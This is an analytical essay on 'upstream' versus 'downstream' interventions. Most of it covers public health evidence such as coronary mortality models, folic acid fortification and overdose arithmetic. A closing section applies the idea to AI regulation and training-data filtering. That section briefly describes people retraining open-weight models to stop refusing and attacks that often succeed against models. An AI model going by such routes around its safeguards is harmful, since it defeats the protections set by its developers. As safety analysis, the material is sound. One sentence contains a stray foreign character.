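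Link and Phelan's theory is about the gap between rich and poor, which can widen while everyone's health improves. If new treatments cut coronary deaths from 200 to 120 per 100,000 among poor people and from 100 to 40 among rich people, the poor death rate would rise from twice the rich rate to three times it, even though the treatments prevented more deaths per 100,000 among the poor. According to *Explaining the Decline in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality in the Netherlands*, the relative gap in coronary disease widened in England and Scotland while death rates were falling. In 2008, British men in the most deprived fifth of areas died early from coronary disease at 1.84 times the rate of those in the least deprived fifth, according to *Equity in healthcare for coronary heart disease, Wales (UK) 2004–2010*.

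Someone who mainly wants to close that gap has good reason to treat the minimum wage, housing and parental leave as health policies, as advised by Link and Phelan. They suggested attaching a "health impact statement" to such proposals. But they didn't estimate how many deaths any of these policies would prevent, and they agreed that dealing with smoking or diet directly can improve the public's health. Their theory therefore doesn't show that spending money on wages saves more lives than spending the same amount on statins.

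### Salt, flour and a Finnish province

Individual measures provide firmer evidence than general theories. Salt raises blood pressure, and people find it hard to avoid because most of it comes in packaged food and restaurant meals. Frieden reports that Finns cut their sodium intake by about 25% over 30 years, and that Britain set four-year salt targets for manufacturers. Those figures don't show how many strokes the change prevented.

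The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study, published in 2021, counted strokes directly. Researchers randomly assigned 600 villages in rural China either to keep using ordinary salt or to receive a free substitute in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the sodium chloride. They followed about 21,000 people for nearly five years. The villages with the substitute had 14% fewer strokes and 12% fewer deaths. This is strong evidence about salt but weaker evidence about salt policy, partly because the participants had already had a stroke or were over 60 with high blood pressure. The trial therefore tested what Rose called a high-risk strategy. The villagers also added most of their salt at home, where researchers could replace it, whereas a British government has to persuade or compel food companies to change their products.

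Adding folic acid to flour is closer to a test of a population strategy. Folic acid helps prevent neural tube defects such as spina bifida, which form in the first month of pregnancy, before many women know they are pregnant, so advice to take tablets often comes too late. Canada required millers to add it to white flour from 1998. The epidemiologist Philippe De Wals and colleagues found that the rate of these defects in seven provinces fell by 46% after the change, from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births.

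The rate fell most in the provinces where it had been highest, by 3.8 per 1,000 in Newfoundland and Labrador but only 0.2 in British Columbia, and the differences between provinces almost disappeared. De Wals and colleagues had no unfortified provinces for comparison, but an earlier randomised trial had already shown that folic acid tablets prevent most repeat cases in women who have had an affected pregnancy. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a convincing case for fortification. Provincial rates can't show whether the poorest women within each province benefited most.

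Efforts to change a whole region's habits are harder to evaluate. From 1972, a project in the Finnish province of North Karelia aimed to reduce smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure across the population. *The North Karelia Project* reports that coronary deaths among men aged 35 to 64 fell from about 690 per 100,000 to about 100 in 2011. But in Finland as a whole, they fell from 470 to roughly the same level. If North Karelia's rate had fallen only by the national percentage, it would have been about 147, so by this comparison, the project accounts for 47 of the 590 deaths avoided per 100,000.

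That estimate is probably too low, because deaths fell faster in North Karelia at first and the rest of the country may have copied what worked there. It still shows how much a simple before-and-after figure can exaggerate. The Finnish data support prevention more generally. Changes in risk factors accounted for all of the fall in deaths in the 1970s and about two-thirds of it over the whole period, with a 20% drop in cholesterol contributing most. Better treatment explains why deaths fell even faster from the 1980s.

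### Why coronary deaths fell

Coronary disease allows a larger comparison between treatment and prevention, because death rates have fallen by at least half in many rich countries while both were improving. Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, asked how much each had contributed to the decline in the United States. If 1980 death rates had continued, about 679,000 Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of coronary disease in 2000. About 338,000 did, which was 341,745 fewer.

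Their model, called IMPACT, adds up many small calculations. For example, hospitals admitted 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 with heart attacks in 2000. About 84% of them received aspirin, which cuts the risk of death by 15%, and 5.4% of such patients would normally die within a year:

102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054 ≈ 696 deaths prevented

For risk factors, the model starts with the number of deaths in 1980, which was 26,352 among women aged 55 to 64. The average systolic blood pressure in this group then fell by 3.09 points. Each 20-point fall halves the risk of coronary death, so a 3.09-point fall prevented 2,701 deaths, equal to about 10% of the 1980 total.

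Treatments accounted for 47% of the reduction in deaths and changes in risk factors for 44%, with the rest unexplained by the model. Lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure, less smoking and more exercise would together have accounted for about 61%, but rising obesity and diabetes offset 17 percentage points of that. These figures are less precise than they look. When Ford and colleagues replaced every input with its lowest or highest plausible value, the share due to treatment ranged from less than 20% to more than 90%, and the share due to risk factors from 34% to 58%.

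Other estimates divide the credit differently:

| Place and period | Treatments | Risk factors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1981–2000 | 42% | 58% | *Equity in healthcare for coronary heart disease, Wales (UK) 2004–2010* |
| Finland, from 1972 | The remainder | About two-thirds | *The North Karelia Project* |
| United States, 1980–2000 | 47% | 44% | Ford and colleagues |
| England, 2000–2007 | About half | Just over a third | *Quantifying Policy Options for Reducing Future Coronary Heart Disease Mortality in England* |

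Across more than 20 countries, treatments usually account for 25–50% of the fall and changes in risk factors for 50–75%. The split depends mainly on the years studied and how much the risk factors changed.

The American result may also overstate the effect of prevention. In *Why Have We Been Dying Less from Coronary Heart Disease*, Guo, Cutler and colleagues (2017) identified a flaw in how the model separated drugs from other causes of lower blood pressure and cholesterol. The model measured the effect of other causes by the change among people not taking drugs. But doctors were treating many more people by 2000, and as those with the highest readings started treatment, the average among everyone else would have fallen even if nobody's diet had improved. After the researchers corrected for this, treatment accounted for two-thirds of the explained fall in deaths and risk factors for one-third.

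Guo and colleagues attributed 159,330 prevented deaths to treatment, the same number as in the original study, but their correction reduced the number for risk factors from about 150,000 to 81,000. If the total to explain is still 341,745, treatment accounts for 47% of it, as before, and risk factors for 24%, with almost 30% unexplained. The result comes from a conference abstract and changes with the size of the correction, but it weakens the case for giving prevention half the credit.

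None of these models measures upstream prevention separately. They count a fall in cholesterol as a change in risk factors whether it came from a law on cooking fats, a newspaper article or a doctor's advice, so they can't show that laws did more than information or advice. At least for coronary disease since 1980, they do refute McKeown's view that treatment makes little difference to a population's death rate.

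One risk factor can also mask progress on another. *Explaining the increment in coronary heart disease mortality in Mexico* reports that smoking there fell from 25.9% in 1980 to 10% in 2012, yet coronary mortality rose by 48% between 1980 and 2010, probably because of obesity and diabetes. The fall in smoking presumably still saved lives, but the death rate alone does not show this.

### Treatment that prevents new cases

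Some treatments both help the patient and prevent new cases, so they belong to both categories in the river story, rescuing people and preventing drownings. HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which keeps the patient well and makes them much less likely to infect a partner. In nine countries, the HPTN 052 trial enrolled 1,763 couples in which only one partner had HIV. Half of the infected partners started treatment at once, and the others waited until their immune systems had weakened. By 2011, 28 people had caught the virus from their partners. Only one of them was in the early treatment group, where the rate of transmission was 96% lower than in the other group.

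Such a reduction can matter more for an epidemic than for any one patient. Suppose each untreated person would infect 1.5 others on average, and treatment prevents 96% of those infections. If 40% of infected people receive treatment from the start, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.96), or about 0.92, so the epidemic shrinks. Real programmes achieve less, because people often infect others before they know they have the virus.

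Frieden places treatment for HIV and tuberculosis in the fourth tier of the pyramid, among clinical measures, but notes that both reduce the spread of infection. The same treatment is downstream in time for the patient, who is already infected, and upstream for a partner who isn't. Heart attack treatment lacks this second effect, since a stent in one person's artery doesn't protect anyone else.

### The inverse evidence law

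Clinical treatments are also easier to test than government policies. McMahon describes complaints of an "inverse evidence law", by which the measures that people think most effective have the least research behind them. A course of tablets is easy to define, its results are easy to count, and researchers can randomly assign it to half of the patients in a trial, but they can't randomly assign half of a country's households to a different tax law.

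The invented town shows another reason. To test the clinic, researchers could compare 1,000 high-risk people who attend it with 1,000 who do not. They would expect 25 heart attacks among those who attend and 50 among those who do not, and chance would typically shift that difference by only about 8. To test the food change, they might compare the whole town with a similar town of 10,000. They would expect 112 heart attacks in the first town and 140 in the second, but chance would typically shift that difference of 28 by about 16, so they couldn't be confident that the food change had worked. The food change prevents more heart attacks than the clinic, but the evidence for it would be weaker even with ten times as many people in the study. The two towns would also differ in other ways, such as their hospitals and employers.

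Researchers often use models instead. For example, *Quantifying benefits of the Danish transfat ban for coronary heart disease mortality* evaluated Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats by putting Danish dietary survey data into a version of the IMPACT model. Such a study can estimate the effect of a law that covers everyone, but it has to assume how much harm each gram of fat does. In *Paradigmatic obstacles to improving the health of populations*, McKinlay (1998) argued that the method of evaluation should suit the level of the intervention, and criticised the use of methods designed for individual behaviour to judge policies for whole populations. *A translational framework for public health research* makes the related point that medical research usually aims to get proven treatments into clinics, where many public health measures would never be used.

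These are good reasons not to treat a lack of trials as proof of failure, but they don't justify assuming success, because the "law" concerns measures that people *think* are most effective. Someone with a useless upstream policy could give the same excuse for having no evidence. Harms are also hard to detect. If a change to the food supply caused one extra death per 1,000 people each year, a comparison of two towns might easily miss it.

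Some upstream measures are also much easier to evaluate than others. The Chinese researchers showed that whole villages can be randomised, and when millers added folic acid to flour, the change was sudden and its effect specific enough to detect in birth records. Higher wages affect many diseases over decades, which is why Link and Phelan valued policies that raise them, but also why the effects of those policies are hard to measure. A government could test whether such policies improve health by introducing them in some regions a few years before others and comparing death rates in the meantime. Until someone does this, the case for adding folic acid to flour is much stronger than the case for expecting a higher minimum wage to save more lives than the same money spent on treatment, although the minimum wage is further upstream.

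## Why upstream and high leverage are different properties

Many people in public health would still expect a higher minimum wage to be a more powerful measure than adding folic acid to flour. An argument along these lines seems to explain why:

1. Harms that keep recurring have root causes.
2. Root causes lie upstream.
3. Acting on a root cause removes all its effects.
4. Therefore, upstream action has the most leverage.

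Few people write the argument out in full, but many rely on parts of it. McKinlay told health workers to turn their attention upstream, "where the real problems lie", and warned of the "ultimate futility" of downstream work. *Medical-Legal Partnerships Reinvigorate Systems Lawyering Using an Upstream Approach*, which is about lawyers who work alongside doctors, treats going upstream and looking for root causes as the same activity. Ross and Kendler found that writers on the social causes of illness often call them "root causes" or "starting points". Each premise of the argument is true of some harms, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every premise were true of all harms.

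### Testing the premises

Some diseases have a single root cause, such as a lack of vitamin C for scurvy or a genetic fault for Tay-Sachs disease. But most have several causes, which can act side by side. Ross and Kendler use a simple model of stomach cancer in which the risk depends on a person's genes and how much processed meat they eat. Suppose a diet high in processed meat adds 2 cases per 1,000 people, and the riskiest gene variant adds 3. Eating less processed meat then prevents 2 cases per 1,000 whichever variant people carry. Neither cause works through the other, so neither is upstream by causal distance, and calling one the root would mean ignoring the other.

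Even in a single causal chain, the root cause depends on where the investigator stops. The law that allowed cigarette advertising had its own causes, such as lobbying by tobacco companies, and the causes of that lobbying included the rules on political donations. People tend to stop at a cause that somebody could change or that somebody is to blame for. Both stopping points are reasonable, so a campaigner and a judge could choose different ones.

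"Root cause" can mean the earliest cause in a chain, which is upstream by definition but may not be powerful, or the cause that offers the most control over the outcome, which can lie anywhere in the chain. Ross and Kendler describe research on parents whose genes seem to influence how much intellectual stimulation they give their children, for example through trips to museums or difficult conversations at dinner. These surroundings then affect how far the children go in school, even when they haven't inherited the gene variants. A teacher who wants to help can't change the parents' genes, which are the upstream cause, but can take the class to a museum.

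Causes nearer the illness are not reliably stronger either. Ross and Kendler cite a 1998 article by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues as an example of the view that interventions become less efficient and less effective further upstream. They give alcohol as a counterexample, since restrictions on its marketing and availability, together with checks for drunk drivers, have done more than treating individuals.

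Acting on a root cause can leave in place the effects that have already accumulated. Suppose a country has a million smokers, and every year 100,000 people start smoking while 100,000 quit or die. If a ban on advertising halves the number who start, the country still has 950,000 smokers a year later. The ban reduces the number of new smokers, but existing smokers are addicted to nicotine and don't need advertisements to keep smoking. Some of their children will also copy them, so smoking can continue to spread after the original cause has gone.

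Leverage also depends on effort, which none of the premises includes. Abolishing poverty might remove a root cause of many diseases, and all its effects, but still prevent fewer deaths per pound than a cheap vaccine. A government would have other good reasons to abolish poverty.

### One hundred overdoses

To compare measures at different distances from a harm, suppose that 100 people in a city die of opioid overdoses every year. Sixty of them began taking opioids because a manufacturer marketed its painkillers aggressively. Of those 60, 20 got the pills from family doctors, 20 from dentists and 20 from pain clinics. The other 40 started on street drugs for reasons unrelated to the manufacturer. All 100 died because the drug stopped their breathing.

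| Measure | Calculation | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the marketing, which halves the deaths it causes | 60 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Close the pain clinics, though half the deaths then occur by another route | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Distribute naloxone, a drug that restores breathing, which works in 80% of overdoses | 100 × 0.8 | 80 |

The marketing is furthest upstream by time, causal distance and responsibility, but restricting it prevents less than half as many deaths as naloxone does. Even ending the marketing completely would prevent only 60 deaths, because it would not help people who started on street drugs.

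Other cities could get a different result. The general formulas are:

deaths prevented at the distant cause = S × h

deaths prevented by closing one route = (S ÷ n) × (1 − d)

deaths prevented at the last step = B × e

S is the number of deaths from the distant cause, and h is the share that a measure prevents by acting on that cause. The deaths divide equally among n routes, and d is the share of a closed route's deaths that occur by another route instead. B is the number of deaths that pass through a last step where someone could intervene, and e is how often the intervention works.

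Acting on the distant cause beats closing one route whenever h is greater than (1 − d) ÷ n. With three routes and half the deaths diverted, the marketing restrictions must prevent more than 17% of the deaths that marketing causes. With ten routes, the threshold falls to 5%. The distant cause is therefore the better target when it works through many routes that can replace one another. Ross and Kendler give smoking as an example. Tobacco smoke contains many carcinogens, which damage cells in different ways, so a few policies that help people stop smoking are more practical than a separate remedy for each kind of damage. Link and Phelan apply the same reasoning to poverty in their theory of fundamental causes.

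When a government raises the tax on one kind of drink, people may switch to others. Australia raised its tax on "alcopops", ready-mixed drinks containing spirits, to reduce harmful drinking, particularly among young women. *Systems change for the social determinants of health* (Carey and Crammond, 2015) reports that people drank more of other kinds of alcohol and that alcohol-related violence did not change. The tax may still have had some effect, but researchers couldn't separate it from the effects of the global financial crisis, a national campaign against binge drinking and new marketing by the drinks industry, which all occurred around the same time.

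Acting at the last step prevents more harm than acting on the distant cause whenever B × e is greater than S × h. In the invented city, naloxone prevents more deaths than the marketing restrictions if somebody is there to give it in at least 38 of the 100 overdoses. If most people overdosed alone and help could reach only 30 of the 100, naloxone would save 24 people and the marketing restrictions would save 30. Later action therefore works best at a bottleneck, a step that most of the harms pass through and that somebody can reach. Overdoses come close to having one, but lung cancer does not. Ross and Kendler warn that drawing causes as a chain can make biology look like this kind of bottleneck, or "funnel", for every social cause, as if medical treatment alone could control any illness.

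McKinlay might have objected that giving naloxone is what the physician in the river story was doing, since someone who survives one overdose can have another. Suppose a quarter of the people whom naloxone saves each year have another overdose the next year that would kill them without it. The number of overdoses then rises from 100 a year and settles at 125, of which naloxone reverses 100, so 25 people die. That is more than the 20 who would die if nobody overdosed again, but far fewer than the 70 who would die under the marketing restrictions alone. The restrictions would lead to fewer deaths only if about nine in ten or more of the people saved overdosed again each year.

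A stronger objection is that the example counts only deaths. The marketing restrictions would also prevent many addictions that would never have been fatal but might have led to the loss of a job or a marriage. Distant causes often have several kinds of effect, as Ross and Kendler point out about clean water and safe working conditions. Counting only one kind underestimates the effect of upstream measures.

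The value of a measure can also depend on what a city is already doing. With both naloxone and the marketing restrictions, 14 people would die (20% of the 70 who would die with the restrictions alone). Together the measures prevent 86 deaths, not the 110 you get by adding their separate effects, because some people would have been saved by either one. In a city that already distributes naloxone, the restrictions therefore prevent only 6 more deaths. Costs can also change which measure ranks higher. If the restrictions cost £1 million and naloxone £4 million, then the restrictions alone prevent 30 deaths per £1 million and naloxone alone prevents 20, so the restrictions would have more leverage even though naloxone prevents more deaths in total.

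### Loops have no upstream end

The marketing clearly came before the overdoses, but causes that form a loop have no such order. Frakt, in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, gives the example of income, which both affects and depends on where people live and work. *From exposure to embedding* describes the social determinants of health in general as both causes and consequences, in feedback loops that keep some people well off and others disadvantaged.

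Suppose 100 people in a city fall ill. Fifty of them lose their jobs, and 40 of those move to cheap, damp flats, where 20 fall ill again. Each round of illness is a fifth the size of the one before it, so there are 125 illnesses in total (100 + 20 + 4 + …). The health and housing departments both describe this loop correctly, but they start their records at different points. The health department starts when people fall ill, and concludes that illness is upstream of bad housing. The housing department starts when people move into the damp flats, and concludes the opposite.

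People need to agree on a starting time before they can agree on whether illness, job loss or moving comes first. This is easy for one patient who fell ill in March, lost her job in June and moved in September. For a whole city, any starting time is arbitrary because on any given day some people are falling ill, some are losing their jobs and others are moving.

They would also need to agree on a boundary. A law on sick pay affects how many ill people lose their jobs, so it's upstream of the loop if nothing in the loop affects the law. But people who lose their jobs may vote for a party that promises better sick pay, so a study that includes elections would put the law inside a larger loop. Lundberg and Östergren (2023), in *Sociala sammanhang och individers handlande*, draw the boundary this widely, arguing that laws, companies and social customs shape what individuals do and that individuals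 shape them in return. Sweden's ban on smoking in restaurants quickly changed how people behaved, but changes in what people consider acceptable can also lead to new laws. Someone who starts cycling to work may make it seem normal to colleagues, who then start cycling too.

The order of particular events is often clear, so Lundberg and Östergren go too far when they conclude that nobody can separate cause from effect in these relationships. Restaurant customers, for example, stopped smoking indoors after the ban, even if changing attitudes had helped bring it about. It is harder to say whether laws in general are upstream of habits in general.

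A measure can have leverage in a loop, even though a loop has no starting point. The strength of the illness loop is the product of its three links, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Halving any one of them lowers the product to 0.1 and the total number of illnesses from 125 to 111. The city could protect the jobs of people who are ill, help them keep their homes or repair the damp flats, and each would prevent 14 illnesses. The best choice therefore depends on what each measure costs and what else it achieves. Protecting jobs, for example, also protects people's incomes.

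### Distance, level and timing

Krieger (2008) argued in *Proximal, distal, and the politics of causation* that the words "proximal" and "distal" confuse four things: space, time, level and causal strength. Ross and Kendler summarise the history. Anatomists used the words for distance from the centre of the body, so the elbow is proximal and the wrist distal. Geologists and other scientists extended them to time. Physics then encouraged the idea that nearer causes are stronger, because forces such as gravity weaken with distance. An epidemiologist who calls a trade treaty a "distal" cause of illness may mean only that it applies to a whole society, but the word also suggests that the treaty's influence is remote and weak.

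Krieger's main example, which Frakt quotes at length, is the cigarette. It is a mass of burning leaves and additives whose smoke carries nicotine and carcinogens deep into the lungs. It is also a profitable product that depends on marketing, taxes, farm workers, land ownership and international treaties. Both descriptions are true at once, and Krieger concluded that levels exist simultaneously, whereas a river's source and mouth are in different places. *Educational note* likewise observes that tobacco smoke seems to be a risk for individuals, but how many people inhale it depends partly on whether the industry has free access to poor and less educated markets.

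The social level at which a cause acts is different from its causal distance from the outcome. A tobacco tax is a national policy, so its social level is high, but it affects a smoker directly when they see the price of a packet of cigarettes and decide whether to buy it. Lundberg and Östergren say more generally that "structural" measures affect health when people encounter them in everyday life. By contrast, a friend who offered the smoker their first cigarette at age 15 acted at the individual level, but is a much more distant cause of today's purchase.

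Krieger also objected on political grounds that people who look further and further upstream for solutions may forget that every policy has winners and losers, including some who will fight to keep things as they are. Krieger therefore favoured campaigns that work at several levels at once and make clear who gains from the present arrangement. One example was the American Legacy Foundation's "Truth" campaign against smoking.

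The cigarette example shows that level isn't a kind of distance. Causal distance can still be a useful idea, because health departments need to describe the order of causes from an advertisement to a tumour. Krieger proposed talking about "levels, pathways, and power" instead, but Ross and Kendler reply that many philosophers find "levels" even more ambiguous than "proximal" and "distal". They would keep the old words and require people to say whether they mean causal order, time or something else. This seems better, since people could use new terms just as loosely.

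Olle Lundberg, a professor of health equity at Stockholm University, takes the river story to be about timing. According to McMahon, he therefore considers it misleading to use the story to separate large social causes from small individual ones. Lundberg and Östergren likewise write that "upstream" first served to show the benefits of prevention and only later came to include the organisation of society.

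Lundberg's account of the metaphor's origin is incomplete, but the warning against confusing early measures with large-scale ones is sound. McKinlay did complain in his article that health workers arrive too late, but his subject from the start was the political economy of illness. He added that the companies that push people into the river later help build a health care system "at some point downstream" to serve needs they helped create. The same company can therefore act both early and late in the story, and McKinlay held it morally responsible for both.

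### Keeping the metaphor because it persuades

Some defenders of the river metaphor accept most of these criticisms. McMahon writes that all metaphors break down under scrutiny, and that it matters more whether this one helps wider audiences understand the social causes of illness and see what they could do about them. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues want to keep it partly because metaphors can build support for policy change. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to get a flu vaccination after reading a description of the virus as a beast or an army than after reading a literal one. In another, people felt more urgency about a "war" against climate change than about a "race" against it. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues also note that metaphors have less influence on people who already hold firm political views.

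These are good reasons to use the metaphor to draw attention to overlooked causes, but not to choose between measures. In the city with 100 overdoses, a speech about who is pushing people into the river might persuade the council to restrict marketing. If the council paid for this by cancelling its naloxone programme, deaths would rise from 20 a year to 70, not counting repeat overdoses. A campaigner can avoid this by telling the story and then comparing what the available measures would achieve.

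### Upstream policies on Meadows' list

Carey and Crammond compared the upstream idea with Meadows' list by classifying the recommendations of five major reports on health inequality. The earliest was Britain's Black Report of 1980, and the later ones included European reviews led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. Carey and Crammond excluded a sixth report because it covered the whole world, and the same recommendation might need a small adjustment in one country and a new paradigm in another. They also excluded recommendations that concerned only individuals' actions. They placed many of the remaining 168 recommendations at more than one point on the list.

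The reports addressed their recommendations to governments, so the measures were upstream by social level, but many of them were shallow. Carey and Crammond used a shortened, five-level version of Meadows' list and placed 122 recommendations at the lowest level, which includes taxes, standards, new programmes and networks of people. Few recommendations would have changed the rules of the system, and none would have strengthened its capacity for self-organisation. The later reports did propose fewer changes to numbers and more changes to paradigms. *Systems Thinking as a Framework for Analyzing Commercial Determinants of Health* finds a similar tendency across public health, where most interventions act on a system's visible elements, such as individuals and their skills.

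One of the most common recommendations was "joined-up government", in which departments such as health, housing and education work together. Many people regard this as a powerful upstream reform. Carey and Crammond place it at two points on Meadows' list, the tenth (the structure of a system) and the sixth (information flows). They report that such reforms usually "wash out" because people in the system adapt and return to their old ways of working.

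Joined-up government also tends to produce a lot of data, which changes little unless somebody has to act on it. Carey and Crammond borrow Meadows' comparison with a pilot, who can respond to the instruments immediately and will suffer for ignoring them. A minister who ignores a report on health inequality usually suffers much less. Carey and Crammond prefer policies that adjust themselves as conditions change. For example, a government could give private schools more money when public schools do well and less when they do badly, so that private schools have a reason to want public schools to succeed.

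Carey and Crammond concluded that how someone intervenes can matter much more than where, and that Meadows' list doesn't closely match the division between upstream and downstream. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. They classified recommendations without measuring what any of them achieved, and their evidence that the effects of joined-up government fade comes from their own earlier research. They also had to adapt the list. Meadows put physical structure in tenth place because roads and dams are so hard to rebuild, but Carey and Crammond consider social structures easier to change. They therefore rank joined-up government low because its effects don't last, rather than because structures are hard to change.

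Some of the classifications are also debatable. Carey and Crammond classified setting a minimum income standard for healthy living as a paradigm change, but reforming taxes and benefits to provide that income as a change at the lowest level. Yet the standard would help nobody until the government paid the money. However they are classified, both measures are government policies and so upstream by social level, but that doesn't determine how deep they are as leverage points.

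Deep changes are also possible downstream, in health care. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural American veterans' access to doctors, contrasts two reforms. One adjusts a number, the distance veterans must live from a government clinic before they can use other doctors. The other would transform the health system by moving the country to single-payer, in which one public body pays for everyone's care. *Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care* applied Meadows' list to Oregon's health plans for people on low incomes, and found that the plans' support for clinics used several kinds of leverage, mostly with medium or high potential for change. Neither study shows that the deeper reforms would make more people healthy.

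A measure can be both upstream and deep. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues recommend following the example of Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. This requirement changes who has power over the rules, long before anyone becomes ill.

The table below sorts four measures by causal distance from illness and by depth on Meadows' list. Depth is only a rough guide to leverage. Naloxone prevented the most deaths in the invented city, yet it would belong in the last row because it acts just before death and strengthens a balancing loop, which is eighth on the list.

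| Combination | Measure | Where it acts | Place on Meadows' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream but shallow | A higher tax on alcopops | On prices, before anyone drinks | Numbers (12th) |
| Downstream but deep | A single-payer health system | On care for people who are mostly already ill | Rules (5th) and possibly goals (3rd) |
| Upstream and deep | Protecting tobacco policy from the industry | On lawmaking, before companies can weaken a law | Power over the rules (within 5th) |
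| Downstream and shallow | A new distance limit for veterans' care | On access to a doctor | Numbers (12th) |

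## The case for placing "upstream" at model training

People who work on AI often use "upstream" to describe a position in a supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model is upstream of the firm that builds a product on it, and that firm is upstream of the product's users. This order doesn't always match the order of events. Suppose a hospital installs an AI note-taker in March, the developer replaces the underlying model in June, and the note-taker records a wrong dose in July. The developer is still upstream of the hospital, although it acted later. Its position also doesn't show who is to blame, because the error could have come from the new model or from the hospital's settings.

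European law uses the supply-chain sense. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "downstream provider" as a provider whose AI system integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or another company's. A software firm that builds a chatbot for a shop is therefore a downstream provider even if it也 made the model, and the shop is the deployer. Article 3 doesn't define an "upstream provider", but *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, describes "upstream actors" as responsible for the model and "downstream actors" as responsible for the system.

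The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers have particular duties because so many other systems depend on their models. They must tell downstream providers what the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data went into it. The AI Act presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

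### Two kinds of safety work

McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, use the two words for kinds of work rather than for companies. Upstream safety means assessing what a model can do in general, such as whether it could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Downstream safety means working out what could go wrong with a particular product in a particular place. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

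Upstream and downstream work also use different methods. A downstream engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and traces it back to basic faults like a sticking valve. The engineer then designs the pump so that no single fault can cause the hazard. Upstream researchers mostly test the finished model, pay experts to attack it, and improve it based on the results.

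McDermid and colleagues think each group could learn from the other. Upstream researchers could pay more attention to common-mode failures, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. Some researchers have proposed using one AI model to check that another is safe, which gives little protection if both learned the same mistakes from the same data. Downstream engineers need to know how general-purpose models tend to fail, such as when the world differs from their training data, and to turn that knowledge into specific questions. The engineers of a self-driving car trained in France might ask whether German road signs have the same meanings and are big enough for the car to detect at the same distance.

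The two groups also have very different ideas of an acceptable failure rate. Traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas attacks on AI models succeeded tens of per cent of the time when McDermid and colleagues wrote. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context. A model that complies with one forbidden request in five would be alarming in a laboratory that handles viruses, but might do no harm in a tool that sorts invoices.

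### Reasons to act at training, and their limits

One model can underlie hundreds of products. If it will tell anyone how to make a nerve agent, all of those products have the flaw, and the developer can fix them all by fixing the model. This reasoning is weaker for flaws that matter only in some settings. If the model confuses adult and child doses, the danger lies mainly in the few products that pharmacists use, and the makers of those products know what checks a pharmacist already carries out. Safety engineers have also found it hard to assess a part without knowing its use, even when the part has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel or to an axle, and report that analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual car.

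A change in training also reaches every product built on the new version, including those that need what the developer removed. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the same virology that a terrorist would ask for. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) therefore proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data with a special marker in front of them, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns which requests to refuse. The method assumes that the developer keeps the model private and controls the marker. The reach of training would also attract censors. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government could use the same filters to remove mentions of events it would rather people forgot. By altering publicly available data, it could even influence models without their developers' knowledge.

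Another argument for acting at training is that people can remove safeguards added later. This is easiest when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run the model without the company's filters, or retrain it until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But someone who can retrain a model to stop refusing can also teach it knowledge that was left out of its original training, so the argument depends on restoring knowledge being much harder than removing refusals. The argument is also weaker for models with private weights, because their developers can keep filters in place and update them soon after discovering a new attack, without training another model.

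Finally, few organisations can afford to train the leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so a regulator would have few to persuade. But training is a bottleneck only while every capable developer cooperates, and other developers catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best private ones. If ten developers filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data and an eleventh publishes an equally capable model without doing so, anyone who wants that knowledge can get it from the eleventh developer's model.

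Outsiders also find it hard to check whether developers are cooperating. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who conceived the best-known filtering experiment, called the big AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training. OpenAI had said it filtered its open-weight model's data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that no company that mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the results.

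### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, ran that experiment and published the results. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. According to EleutherAI's summary, *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms and the training collection had over 400 million documents. About 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The strongest filter removed the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents for the last stage of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

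They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that kept them from comparing the options. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably.

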